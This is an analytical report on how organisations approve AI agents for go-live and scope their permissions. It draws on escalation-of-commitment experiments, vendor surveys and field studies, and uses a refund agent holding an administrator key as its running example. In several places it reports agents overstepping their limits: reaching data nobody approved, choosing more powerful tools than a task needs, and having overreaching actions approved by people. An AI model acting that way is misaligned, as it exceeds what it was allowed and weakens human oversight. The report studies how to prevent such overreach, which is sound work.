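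In research on first impressions, participants first read that market share accounted for 70% of a valve's financial success and market growth for 8%. They later learned that market share was worse than forecast and growth was better, but nothing suggested that the importance of either had changed. Even so, they tended to give more weight to whatever had gone better than expected and less to whatever had gone worse. A manager who enjoyed the refund agent's demonstration could similarly decide that fast refunds matter more than they used to and access to the order system matters less.

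The valve was already on sale, so the experiment is closer to narrowing a working agent's permissions than to refusing a go-live. A manager has a better reason to leave the refund agent alone, because it does its job and the valve was a failure. But half the participants didn't withdraw the valve even though they could see from the figures that they should. A manager deciding whether to narrow an agent's permissions rarely has such figures, so a favourable impression may have even more influence.

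### Can a rule set in advance make people stop?

If people misread bad news when it arrives, deciding beforehand how to respond might help. With a stopping rule, for example, a company commits to withdrawing a product if its market share falls below 20%.

The early experiments disagreed about stopping rules set in advance. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several techniques and found that among the most effective were setting minimum targets in advance and making a bad outcome less threatening to the person who has to admit it. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed attempt by other researchers to repeat the results, but that attempt concerned the effects of holding people accountable, not minimum targets.

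Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested five remedies on senior executives. Biyalogorsky and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier study, report that 45% to 100% of these executives kept a failing product, depending on the condition, while all 20 academic experts who saw the financial information would have dropped it. (They also report that 27 of 41 executives in one condition stopped, which would mean that only 34% continued and doesn't fit this range.)

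Giving the executives better information didn't help much, and neither did asking them to write their own stopping rule at the time of the launch. Some ignored the rule they had written. The researchers thought managers find it hard to write an accurate rule for a complicated decision. When the rule came from an informed outsider, the executives distorted the bad news less and were more willing to stop.

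For AI agents, this is a reason not to let the delivery team write its own refusal criteria. It also suggests that a longer security report is a poor substitute for a rule, because an approver who already believes in the agent can read another ten pages about its key and stay just as confident.

Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, found that even a rule set by someone else can make people less likely to stop. In the first of two classroom experiments, 128 MBA students considered the valve company, and Liang told some of them that the valve needed a market share of at least 25%. After two years the share was 23.75%, below the minimum, but 72.6% of the students with the rule kept the valve, compared with 50.8% of those without it. In the second experiment, with 129 students, the minimum was 10%, and the instructions also said that the company should end the project if the valve missed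 it. The share was 9.5%, and 60% of the students with the rule continued, compared with 42.9% of those without it. This difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

| Students who kept the valve | Made the launch decision, no rule | Made the launch decision, rule | New to the decision, no rule | New to the decision, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum 25%, result 23.75% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 35.5% | 68.8% |
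| Minimum 10%, result 9.5% | 60% | 65% | 25% | 56% |

Liang attributes the effect to the minimum becoming a new, easier goal. A result of 23.75% is disappointing compared with the original forecast but looks like a near miss compared with the 25% minimum, and people try harder when they think they are close to a goal. The rule had the largest effect on students who had played no part in the launch. Most of them judged the valve by its prospects and dropped it when there was no rule, but most kept it when there was one.

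The rule made no significant difference to students who had made the launch decision, but this is weak evidence that it has no effect. The first experiment had only 30 people in each group, so it would probably have missed a difference much smaller than 30 percentage points. Liang also tested only narrow misses, so the rule might have worked if the share had fallen to 12%.

A refusal criterion can be written so that a near miss is impossible, for example by refusing the go-live if the refund agent holds an administrator key. A criterion that requires the agent to handle 95% of test cases correctly has the weakness Liang describes, because a sponsor will argue that 94% is practically a pass. A sponsor could make the same argument about an error budget, which is also numerical and stops new releases once a service has failed more than an agreed amount.

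Liang's students could also disregard the rule without asking anyone. At an approval gate, an agent that meets a refusal criterion should stay switched off unless someone senior orders an override. That person has to break the rule openly, which may be harder than deciding privately that 23.75% is close enough. Nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to override a rule openly. Liang still advises companies to use stopping rules and to train decision-makers to follow them.

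### Rules that stop too much

A limit set in advance can also end work that should continue. In *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, Heath (1995) argued that people set a mental budget for a project and track their spending against it, which may lead them to stop at the wrong time. In a laboratory study with real money, Heath found that people gave up investments they should have continued.

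Suppose the retailer has already spent $90,000 on the refund agent, needs another $30,000 to finish it, and expects it to save $100,000. The $90,000 is gone whatever the retailer decides, so finishing the project would leave the company $70,000 better off than cancelling it. Someone who compares the total cost of $120,000 with the expected saving will cancel the project and lose that $70,000.

A security criterion can go wrong in a similar way if it measures something other than the remaining risk. For example, if the rule is to refuse any agent with more than ten permissions, an approver who follows it correctly would stop an agent with 11 harmless permissions and let through one with three dangerous ones.

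### A different person for the second decision

When there was no stopping rule, bringing in a new decision-maker had the largest effect in Liang's experiments. The proportion who kept the valve fell from 66.7% to 35.5% in the first experiment and from 60% to 25% in the second. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested the idea in a working organisation instead of a classroom and found conditional support. Biyalogorsky and colleagues mention a study of commercial lending in which a change of decision-maker reduced but didn't eliminate escalation.

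Liang's newcomers may have been much more willing to stop because they hadn't had to assess the product beforehand, whereas the less involved participants in Biyalogorsky and colleagues' experiment had studied the forecasts before the launch. Biyalogorsky and colleagues found that a high opinion of the product was enough to make people continue, and someone with no responsibility for the launch can still hold one. They recommend choosing a person with no prior beliefs about the product.

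For the refund agent, an approver from another department may therefore not be independent enough. If the product owner invites the approver to the demonstration, the approver may form the same favourable impression as everyone else. The retailer could have the approver read the list of permissions before watching the demonstration. This takes almost no extra effort, though no one has tested whether it works.

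### People who approve what AI agents do

In 2026, researchers began to publish experiments in which people control AI agents directly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who approved an agent's actions case by case, people who wrote a permission policy in advance, and people who used an automatic mode. The experiment measured how often each arrangement blocked overreach, meaning actions beyond what the agent should have done.

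In the initial sample of 94 people, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval: 9.8 to 40.2 points). Only 16 of the 94 had written policies, but the result was similar after the researchers recruited more.

This counts against the idea that deciding in advance is always safer. But a permission policy can also allow actions, which then go ahead without anyone checking them, whereas a refusal criterion can only stop an agent, and the reviewer still examines everything else. The participants were also writing rules for an agent whose help they wanted, much like the executives who wrote stopping rules for their own products.

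Case-by-case approval wasn't reliable either. People who decided case by case approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions the agent asked them about (40%). People who had written a policy approved 133 of 199 (67%), but they saw only the actions their policies had referred to them, so the policies may not have caused the difference. An organisation that lets an agent go live with broad permissions because a person will approve each risky action should expect that person to approve many that they shouldn't.

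Such mistakes may happen because an action can look harmless until the reviewer considers what the agent has already done. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines this possibility in an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions to approve or deny an agent's actions, using one of four screens. Two of the screens contained identical facts, but one listed earlier events chronologically and the other organised them around their combined consequences. The refund agent poses the same difficulty if it changes the receiving account before it issues a refund.

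Both experiments concern single actions by an agent that is already running. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested people who approve an agent's go-live. Approving a go-live differs from answering a permission prompt because the approver has to consider everything the agent might do over the following months, and a refusal affects colleagues who have worked towards the date.

This second difference leaves much of the case for refusal criteria untested. In the valve experiments, participants who stopped the product disappointed nobody, so the results help to show whether a rule changes the decision, but not whether colleagues think better of an approver who can cite one. A researcher could test both by giving approvers the refund agent's file on a Thursday, with or without a written ban on administrator keys, and asking other people to play the sponsor and judge each refusal.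 With about 90 approvers in each group, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting an increase in refusals from 50% to 70%.

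## Surveys of organisations that deploy agents

In 2026, several security companies paid for surveys about the pressure to approve AI, who signs off on agents and how much access agents have. Most respondents have some responsibility for these decisions at work, unlike the students who made decisions about a hypothetical valve. But most of the companies also sell software that restricts or monitors AI agents, and alarming results help them sell it.

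People choose whether to answer a survey, and some samples also leave out the organisations most likely to have refused an agent. Delinea's *Uncovering the Hidden Risks of the AI Race* (2026) covers only people whose organisations were already using or piloting AI, so it excludes any company that had turned down every AI project.

### Pressure to approve

Delinea, which sells access-control software, had the research firm Censuswide survey 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries. Of these, 90% reported pressure on security teams to loosen access controls so that AI-driven automation would work, but only about a fifth called the pressure strong. Ordman (2026) announced the 90% figure in *Delinea Report Finds 90% of Organizations Pressure Security Teams* without distinguishing strong pressure from weaker pressure.

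Delinea doesn't define pressure or give the wording of its question, so the answers don't distinguish mild pressure from severe. A reviewer could reasonably report pressure if the retailer's sponsor asked on Thursday whether the refund agent would be ready for Friday, and a reviewer whose sponsor threatened to replace them would give the same answer.

The same respondents described what happens when security requirements conflict with business speed. Fewer than a third said their organisations consistently enforce the requirements. About a quarter said they grant exceptions case by case. Another quarter said they switch controls off temporarily or give standing access, which stays on whether or not anyone is using it. About 11% said people bypass the controls with unapproved tools. An exception isn't always a failure, because an approver may grant one after examining the risk. Without the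 exceptions, a little over a third of respondents described a clear weakening of controls, far fewer than the 90% who reported pressure.

*Securing the AI-Powered Enterprise* (2026), from the security company Trend Micro, reports a Sapio Research survey of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers, 67% of whom had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. Lagonsin (2026), in *Australian boards pressured to rush AI despite risks*, gives wording that may be closer to the original question and refers to AI initiatives that posed "potential" security or compliance risks. Almost any AI project poses a potential risk, so a manager could say yes without having approved anything dangerous, or anything at all.

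Trend Micro adds in its announcement, *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), that one in seven described the concerns as "extreme" but overridden. This is the closest any of the surveys comes to counting overrides. The figure could mean one in seven of all respondents, about 530 people, or one in seven of those who felt pressure, about 350. Either way, a concern can be overridden without anyone having formally refused the launch. Trend Micro attributes the pressure to competitors and internal demand, and neither it nor Delinea reports asking about delivery dates.

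Managers who want AI projects approved faster may also want more effective controls. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Of these, 87% said AI projects need faster authorisation to keep their company competitive. Of that group, 91% (about 79% of the full sample) also wanted more effective approval and control. Strong governance was among the highest priorities for 45% of all respondents, compared with 26% for deploying AI as quickly as possible.

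Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed 306 chief information security officers (CISOs) and other security executives. It reports that 48% of their organisations put innovation ahead of security, and that only 31% of respondents felt fully aligned with their executives and board on acceptable AI risk. Only 12% of US respondents felt fully aligned, but that is about five people out of about 43.

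### A reputation for nagging

Security staff complained of pressure before companies had AI agents to approve. In a Trend Micro survey of 5,321 IT and business professionals, 82% of decision-makers said they had felt pressured to play down cyber risks to their boards (Channel Futures, 2021). Bharat Mistry, a director at Trend Micro, said IT leaders were censoring themselves for fear of seeming repetitive or too negative.

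For Trend Micro's *The CISO Credibility Gap* (2024), Sapio Research interviewed 2,600 IT leaders responsible for cybersecurity, and 79% had felt such pressure. Of these, 43% (about 34% of everyone interviewed) thought it was because boards saw them as repetitive or nagging. Almost as many thought boards saw them as too negative.

Written refusal criteria are said to keep an approver from seeming obstructive, and these answers suggest that the problem is common. But the IT leaders were guessing what their boards thought of them, and they were reporting risks, not refusing a launch. This Week Health's *CISOs under pressure from boards to downplay cyber risk* also mentions contrary findings from Proofpoint, another security company, in which 84% of CISOs reported an improved understanding with their boards, up from 62% a year earlier. Both results could be true, since a board can understand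 a risk and still prefer a milder description of it.

Trend Micro found that 46% of the IT leaders had gained credibility when they could measure the business value of their security strategy, but it didn't report whether a written rule would have helped. The finding is a reason to include an estimated loss in a refusal as well as a rule, though Trend Micro sells a product that gives boards such measurements.

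Many approvers may have no written rule to cite. In Trend Micro's 2026 survey, 38% of organisations had comprehensive AI policies, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 31% had formally adopted a policy on using AI agents. Even these policies may not include conditions for refusing a go-live. Trend Micro asked the same 3,700 people about policies and pressure, so it could check whether those with a comprehensive policy felt less pressure and whether their companies overrode fewer of their concerns. That comparison would be more direct evidence of whether policies help than the separate figures for policies and pressure.

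### Who approves agents

Two websites disagree about what a widely repeated figure of about 14% for full security approval measures. The figure comes from a report on agent security by Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents and surveyed 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that barely 14% of development teams have full approval for their new agents. Shadow AI Watch, a less established website, reports that 14.4% of agents went live with full security and IT approval. It also describes the survey of 750 executives as separate, so the figure may not come from them. Gravitee's announcement of the report doesn't include the figure, so it can't be used to check which version is right.

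The two readings can differ widely. If 14.4% of organisations fully approve all their agents, the rest fully approve half of theirs, and every organisation has the same number of agents, then 57% of agents have full approval. An agent without full approval may also have been reviewed, because Shadow AI Watch includes partially approved agents in the other 85.6%. Until Gravitee's question is clear, the figure is poor evidence that organisations skip their approval gates.

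A smaller survey is more useful because it covered who approves deployments. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) questioned 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that chief information or technology officers approve 54.5% of deployments, while chief security officers do so in 15.8% of organisations. Both figures are probably shares of organisations, because they correspond to 110 and 32 of the 202 respondents.

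A chief technology officer is usually responsible for both delivering technology and keeping it safe. If Holmstrom and Milgrom are right about people with one measured task and one unmeasured task, a technology chief who approves agents will favour the delivery date. But a security chief who can't approve an agent may still be able to block one, and the published results don't show how common this is.

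Some organisations may have no separate approver. Okta found that 20% leave the management of agents to whichever team deployed them, case by case. Other agents are shadow agents, which people deploy without going through the organisation's approval gate. In Delinea's survey, 53% of respondents regularly found unapproved AI tools and agents using company systems or data. That figure includes ordinary chatbots, so the share with shadow agents must be lower, perhaps much lower.

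### Why permissions stay broad

Delinea asked respondents for the biggest barrier to reducing standing access for AI agents and other automated accounts.

| Biggest barrier | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Performance or reliability concerns | 25% |
| Business expectations for speed | 18% |
| Lack of viable alternatives | 15% |
| Limits of tools or platforms | 15% |
| Dependence on existing architecture or older systems | 14% |
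| No single biggest barrier | 12% |

The most common answer fits the claim that people protect a system that works. The engineer who hesitates to remove a permission in case refunds stop on Wednesday is worried about reliability. Speed came second, so deadlines are probably only part of why permissions stay broad.

Many respondents also seem to have known the risk. In the same survey, 73% agreed that standing access increases risk and 74% said they needed it to keep systems running, so at least 47% agreed with both. Sixty-eight percent said security teams often accept standing access under operational pressure. Some of these people may be right to leave standing access in place, as the retailer's manager was when an interruption would have cost $700,000. The answers also cover conventional programs, whose needs are easier to predict than an agent's.

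Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at the security company Illumio, describes the same reluctance in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. He says it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the work that made it useful. Organisations therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." Gerald Auger, a security consultant whom Delinea quotes, says that when someone switches off a control temporarily, nobody ever switches it back on.

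Both men are speaking from experience. The survey behind Nandakumara's remark covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers and found that 62% had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. It did not establish how many added them later. To support his explanation, the survey would have to track agents after launch and record which permissions their owners removed.

The same survey asked people to name their two main controls for AI. Defining what an agent may do was the least popular answer, chosen by a quarter of respondents. If everyone named two controls, there were at most eight options and the votes must have been fairly evenly spread, so last place is weak evidence of neglect. Containing the agent from outside was among the most popular answers, and some who chose it may have had permission limits in mind.

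The best-known result in Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* has a similar weakness. In the survey, 94% of leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. Nearly half of the confident leaders were only "somewhat confident". If they are counted as confident, at least 61% of all respondents were confident without using least privilege, but that minimum falls to 16% if only the "very confident" are counted.

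Cequence also writes that the remaining two-thirds of organisations use broad standing permissions. SecureWorld's more detailed account says 46% do, most of which review the permissions periodically. Nearly 11% give an agent all the permissions of the person who deployed it, and almost 9% have no consistent process. An organisation that copies an employee's permissions has not tried to work out what the agent needs, whereas one that reviews broad access every few months may be narrowing it.

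According to Cequence, about three in ten agent pilots had stalled or ended, and many left behind credentials that nobody removed. Reluctance to disturb a working agent can't explain the leftover credentials, because these agents no longer did anything. Either nobody was responsible for removing them, or the person responsible had more urgent work. The same neglect probably explains some of the broad access that working agents hold, and putting an expiry date on that access would remove it without any argument about whether the agent works.

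Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* describes a survey by 1Password, which sells credential management tools. The company questioned 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies in May and June 2026. At about four in ten organisations, agents could reach data they weren't approved to access. Across the survey, agents accessed about twice as much data as had been approved.

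If agents at the other organisations stayed exactly within their approval, and each organisation counts equally, agents at the four in ten organisations must have touched about 3.5 times what people had approved. Many of 1Password's respondents were probably estimating rather than measuring, since only 49% of the people in Illumio's survey could see and audit every action an agent takes. The finding that 40% of developers said they grant agents persistent access is more dependable, because the developers were reporting their own actions.

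### Reviews that delayed or stopped projects

Other results suggest that approvers refuse fairly often. SecureWorld reports that security or governance reviews had delayed or stopped an agent's deployment at 67.8% of the organisations in EMA's survey. ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects* describes a survey by Aikido, a software security company, in which 76% of organisations had stopped, restricted or rolled back AI projects in the past year. In a survey by Apono, which sells access-management software, 98% of cybersecurity respondents said security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, reduced their scope or added review steps, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

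Small delays and restrictions can count in these surveys. A three-day delay to the refund agent would count in EMA's, and removing one of the agent's twelve functions could count in Aikido's and Apono's. ITPro's headline describes firms as halting projects, although some may only have restricted them. Only 2.5% of EMA's respondents, or five organisations, had paused their deployment of agents over risk or governance concerns. Still, the second claim predicts that people will resist restricting a project, so Aikido's 76% is evidence against it if much of that figure consists of restrictions on agents already in use. Aikido would need to report its three categories separately to show this.

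Widespread pressure on security teams can coexist with frequent refusals. People have little reason to press an approver who lets everything through, so some of the pressure reported in Delinea's survey may come from organisations whose approval gates work. A fall in reported pressure could therefore be a bad sign if it meant that security teams had stopped objecting.

Help Net Security's *AI deployments are stretching enterprise security to its limits* reports on a survey by NetFoundry, a network security company, in which changes to network rules and access controls delayed AI deployments by eight days on average. More than half of respondents named security reviews, compliance checks and coordination between teams as the biggest obstacles to making those changes. In Delinea's survey, 34% said problems with identity and access controls had delayed releases or AI projects. A retailer that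 expected to wait eight days for every agent would have good reason to start the review earlier, but its employees would also have a motive to avoid it.

Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports what may be a move towards caution. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked people at organisations that use autonomous agents whether their organisations let some changes reach live systems after automated checks alone, or were building towards this within a year. The share who said yes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, while the share who expected to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%.

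The August survey had 140 respondents, but 16% of them deployed no autonomous agents, so the 56% describes about 118 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but these were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. July's respondents were a separate group. More of the August group had the final say over purchases, but that doesn't explain the fall, which was larger among such people, from 88% to 61%. Other differences between the groups might explain it, since companies don't usually change how they approve software within a month.

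Even a real fall would concern changes to live systems, not the decision to let an agent go live. Respondents still had reason for caution. Among those whose organisations test AI before deploying it, 61% said that within the past year an agent or other AI feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure that affected customers.

### Haste and incidents

None of the published survey results compare agent launches in a way that could link deadlines to weaker reviews. A survey could do this by asking each organisation about the last agent it launched: when the launch date was set, how long the review took, what the reviewer found and whether the approver let the agent through. The closest substitutes are a few results that compare faster organisations with slower ones, or at least describe the faster ones.

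In the survey Pogorelec describes, 46% of companies that had deployed or expanded AI at speed reported security, privacy or compliance problems, and 25% reported losing visibility or control, or losing track of agents' permissions. Without the same figures for companies that moved slowly, it is impossible to tell whether speed made any difference.

In Aikido's survey, 98% of teams that release software several times a day had stopped, restricted or rolled back an AI project, compared with 76% of all organisations. But a team that releases more often has more chances for something to go wrong. If each of either team's releases has a 1% chance of causing a problem, a team with 52 releases a year has a 41% chance of at least one problem, and a team with 250 has a 92% chance. Aikido would have to report problems per release to show that faster teams are more careless.

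Okta asked security executives how mature their controls over agents were. Among organisations at the lowest level, which were only starting to discover where they used AI, 61% put innovation ahead of security, and 18% could not identify or stop a rogue agent, compared with 5% of all organisations. Okta defines its lowest level by a lack of formal controls and its highest by automated, real-time ones, so organisations at the lowest level were bound to find it harder to stop an agent, however slowly they had deployed it. The survey therefore doesn't establish that haste leaves companies less able to control their agents.

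## Field studies of software teams, access rights and release approvals

Survey respondents describe events from memory. Researchers can check those descriptions by spending time with a team or by comparing the permissions people hold with the ones they use. Hardly any field studies cover AI agents yet, so most of the evidence comes from studies of ordinary software teams, employees' user accounts and changes to banks' computer systems.

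### A development team after a security audit

*Can Security Become a Routine?* (2017) describes a software development group whose product was tested by security consultants. The consultants reported the vulnerabilities they found and trained the group in security. Researchers followed the group during and after this work. Its members came to understand security better and dealt with the vulnerabilities, but they did so as part of their existing work on stabilising the product and kept developing new features as before. They acknowledged that something needed to change but defended the structure that prevented it.

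The retailer could react in the same way to a review of its refund agent. The engineer might replace the administrator key because the reviewer objected, then build the next agent with another one because that is the usual way to get a prototype running. The reviewer would find the same fault every time. A rule that the engineer knows before creating the key might prevent this, though the researchers didn't test one.

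The multitask model explains the group's behaviour better than normalisation of deviance does, because security remained "intangible" during work on features, whereas anyone can see whether a feature is finished. Normalisation of deviance doesn't fit well because the group's members could still see the problem. But the researchers studied only one group, and they studied an audit, not a release decision.

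Security staff may also misunderstand how a team works. Becker, Parkin and Sasse (2017), in *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture*, explain that security managers usually write policies from the official description of a business process. Daily practice differs, so the policies get in people's way. A reviewer who reads only the refund agent's design document would conclude that the agent never needs to change the account that receives a refund. Someone in customer service could explain that it does, because customers' cards expire.

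People don't always act on their good intentions. Bondar and Assal (2026), in *Security issues should be addressed immediately regardless of who created it*, interviewed seven system administrators and surveyed 124 about how they decide which vulnerabilities to fix. Security is typically among the first things they consider, but it competes with their other priorities. The paper's title expresses an opinion about what people should do, and the members of the development group also agreed that they should change.

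### How administrators come to grant too much

When a system wrongly denies someone access, an administrator has to find out why. Often the administrator changes a setting, asks the person to try again, and makes a broader change if the first one didn't work. The complaints stop whether the person ends up with just enough access or far too much, so the administrator gets no signal that a fix went too far.

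*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) examined 486 access-denied cases. In about 38% of them, the fix introduced a security misconfiguration, often through trial and error. The researchers argue that poor feedback is a fundamental cause, because many programs report that they have denied access but don't give administrators enough information to fix the problem precisely.

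An error message that doesn't name the missing permission could undo an attempt to narrow an agent's permissions. Suppose an engineer removes nine of a refund agent's twelve functions, and some refunds then fail with the message "access denied". The quickest repair is to restore the administrator key, which gives the agent all its old permissions again, and the engineer learns not to touch them. If the message named the missing permission, the engineer could restore only that one and leave the other eight switched off.

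Broad permissions can therefore persist even if nobody is attached to the agent or wants to protect it. This is an alternative explanation for some of the behaviour behind the second claim. The remedy is also easier, since it involves improving an error message rather than changing a manager's incentives.

Cloud services make precise permissions hard to set. Hashmi, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Cloud*, analysed about 251,900 questions and answers on security and privacy that programmers posted on Stack Overflow between 2008 and 2024. They describe misconfiguration as a leading cause of security and privacy incidents, and say it often results from the platforms' complexity. People post when they are stuck, so the posts can't show how often administrators get permissions right.

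### Permissions that people hold and permissions they use

The largest recent measurement comes from Oso and Cyera, two companies that sell security products for AI. For Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), they analysed 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers, an average of 1,500 each. Over 90 days, the workers used 4% of them, about 60 each. Almost a third of workers could change or delete sensitive data.

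The 4% figure probably overstates how much unneeded access a typical active employee has. According to SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance*, users who took any action used 17% of their permissions. If both percentages are shares of all the permissions in each group, the active users held about 24% of the total (4 ÷ 17), and the other 76% belonged to people who did nothing with their access for three months. A company could remove much of that unused access by closing dormant accounts, without working out which permissions anyone's job requires.

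These figures are about people, but they also matter for agents that run with an employee's access. Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) argues that agents will use permissions their human owners never touch. This is a prediction, but it has some support from Yang and colleagues' tests, in which several models chose powerful tools when weaker ones would have done the job. For example, an agent may try deleting order records the first time a simpler method fails, even if the employee whose access it uses has had the right to do so for ten years and never thought of it.

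Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) describes its research as the first empirical study of how employees use their permissions in practice, so it isn't surprising that nobody seems to have published comparable figures for AI agents. A company could produce its own figures by comparing each agent's credentials with that agent's log.

### What a usage log can show

A usage log records which permissions an agent has used and when. To find permissions that might be removed, an engineer lists everything the agent is allowed to do and crosses off whatever appears in the log. If a refund agent has handled thousands of requests in three months without editing a price, the engineer has good reason to think it can do its job without that permission.

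The method works badly for permissions that an agent rarely needs. If the need arises at random, λ times a year on average, the chance that it never arises during T years of logging is e^(−λT). For a need that averages once a year and a 90-day log, this is e^(−0.25), or about 78%.

| How often the agent needs the permission, on average | Chance that a 90-day log misses it | Chance that a one-year log misses it |
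|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 5% | Almost zero |
| Four times a year | 37% | 2% |
| Once a year | 78% | 37% |
| Once in five years | 95% | 82% |

The first row gives a rough rule for reading a 90-day log. If the log shows no use of a permission, an engineer can be fairly confident that the agent needs it less than about once a month, but can't conclude much more. Oso's claim that workers have ten times the access they need goes too far, because Oso measured only the access they used over 90 days.

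Some rare needs arise at the same time each year. If the retailer raises the refund limit only during the January sales, a log from April to June will miss the change, but a log of any full year will include it. Emergencies are harder to capture because they follow no schedule. If the agent cancels orders only when a supplier recalls a product, the retailer could wait years for an example, though it may badly need the permission when a recall happens.

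A log can also make a permission look more necessary than it is. If an agent looks up orders with an administrator tool, the log records the use of that tool, even if a read-only tool would have worked. In the earlier example, the fact that the agent sent 40 refunds to new accounts doesn't show that an agent, rather than a person, should send them.

The engineer therefore has to combine the log with other information. People who know the business can name the yearly and emergency tasks. The engineer can switch off a doubtful permission without deleting it, so that someone can restore it within minutes. The retailer can compare the harm from a failed attempt with the harm the permission could do. If an agent can't cancel orders during a recall, it could ask a person to do it, but order records that it wrongly deletes may be lost for good.

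### How colleagues see security staff

The claim that written refusal criteria protect approvers assumes that colleagues see security staff as obstructive. For *CISOs and Organisational Culture*, Ashenden and Sasse interviewed five senior security managers in oil, banking, insurance, media and government about their efforts to raise employees' awareness of security. They studied the managers' choice of words as well as their opinions. All five thought security was hard to sell and that employees saw it as an add-on and an "impediment" to their jobs.

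The source of this belief wasn't clear. The managers mostly sent messages to employees without finding out how employees received them. Only one described surveying staff, and that survey was about whether people trusted the company's network. Ashenden and Sasse concluded that the managers had accepted their unpopularity and didn't expect the business to take them seriously. Trend Micro's surveys of security executives have the same weakness.

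One interviewee blamed the "treacle of middle management". He thought senior managers wanted to do the right thing, but middle managers had conflicting objectives and nobody had given them a way to follow the security policy as well. The retailer's product owner would be in this position if the same executive both demanded a Friday launch and told everyone to take security seriously. A reviewer who finds the product owner uncooperative may be dealing with a problem the executive created.

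Ashenden and Sasse also suggest that senior managers benefit when security remains a technical speciality. They can satisfy regulators by appointing a specialist, then excuse bypassing security by stressing the importance of their business tasks. If so, a refusal would be harder to dismiss if the managers had agreed to its grounds beforehand, because they could no longer treat it as the specialist's concern alone.

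The interviews contain a little evidence that outside rules help. The managers often presented security as a matter of complying with laws and standards. One had misgivings about following a security standard but found it useful because auditors expected it. Another said the awareness programme was strong in the United States partly because of the regulator and the culture there. These managers relied on the authority of a rule when their own was weak, as an approver might rely on a written refusal criterion. But the managers were talking about training employees, and Ashenden and Sasse didn't ask the employees whether the rules changed their opinion of anyone.

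A later study, *Cyber security is a dark art* (2022), did include people outside the security department. It draws on interviews with 15 CISOs and six senior leaders, mostly at multinationals based in the United Kingdom, held between October 2019 and July 2020. It concludes that the CISO acts as a soothsayer for the organisation, which is an awkward role for someone refusing a launch. If colleagues regard a warning as a prophecy, they can't check it, and every launch that goes well makes the next warning less believable. If the CISO instead refuses because the agent holds an administrator key, anyone can check that it does.

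Security staff can also think poorly of their colleagues. Hielscher, Menges and colleagues (2023) held five workshops over eight months with 30 members of a Swiss community of CISOs. Their paper takes its title from the view that employees who don't accept the time security takes are not aware enough. A CISO who believes this will respond to complaints about a slow review by arranging more training. But the employees may understand the risk well and still be right that the review takes too long.

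### Do outside approvals prevent failures?

DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, has produced the best-known evidence that slow approvals do harm. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* used a survey of almost 1,000 people, most of them engineers or managers. It measured performance by how often a team released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, how long the team took to restore a failed service, and what share of its changes caused failures. Teams in the lowest group, which made up 12% of the sample, released software between once a month and once every six months. Between 46% and 60% of their changes caused failures, compared with at most 15% in every other group.

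Some organisations required a board or senior manager outside the team to approve significant changes. Their staff were 2.6 times as likely as other respondents to be in the lowest performance group. Most would still be outside that group if, for example, half of all respondents worked under such a rule, because about 17% of those staff would be in it, compared with 7% of the others. Part of the association also follows from the definition of performance, which includes how long a change takes to reach users, and waiting for approval adds to that time.

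The result about failures matters more, because outside approval is meant to prevent them. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower share of failed changes. A sentence about its earlier research implies the opposite, but it contradicts the rest of the passage and is probably a mistake. DORA did find support for one way approval could make failures more likely. If every change has to wait, teams release less often and put more into each release, and large releases are riskier.

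Slow approval of an agent's permissions could similarly encourage the broad access it is supposed to prevent. If the retailer's approver takes a month to consider each new permission, the engineer has a reason to request all twelve functions at the start, including those the agent may never need.

DORA's results don't establish that outside approval causes poor performance. The researchers surveyed people at one point in time, and an organisation may have introduced the approvals because its changes kept failing, which DORA says is a common response. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees also performed worse. DORA thinks this is partly because of their heavy approval processes, but they also have older and more entangled systems. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so they probably knew more than average about the methods it recommends.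 Only about 1% worked in information security.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, analysed more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019. Its study, *Implementing technology change*, used the firms' own records.

| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1,000,000 | 1.6% |
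| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

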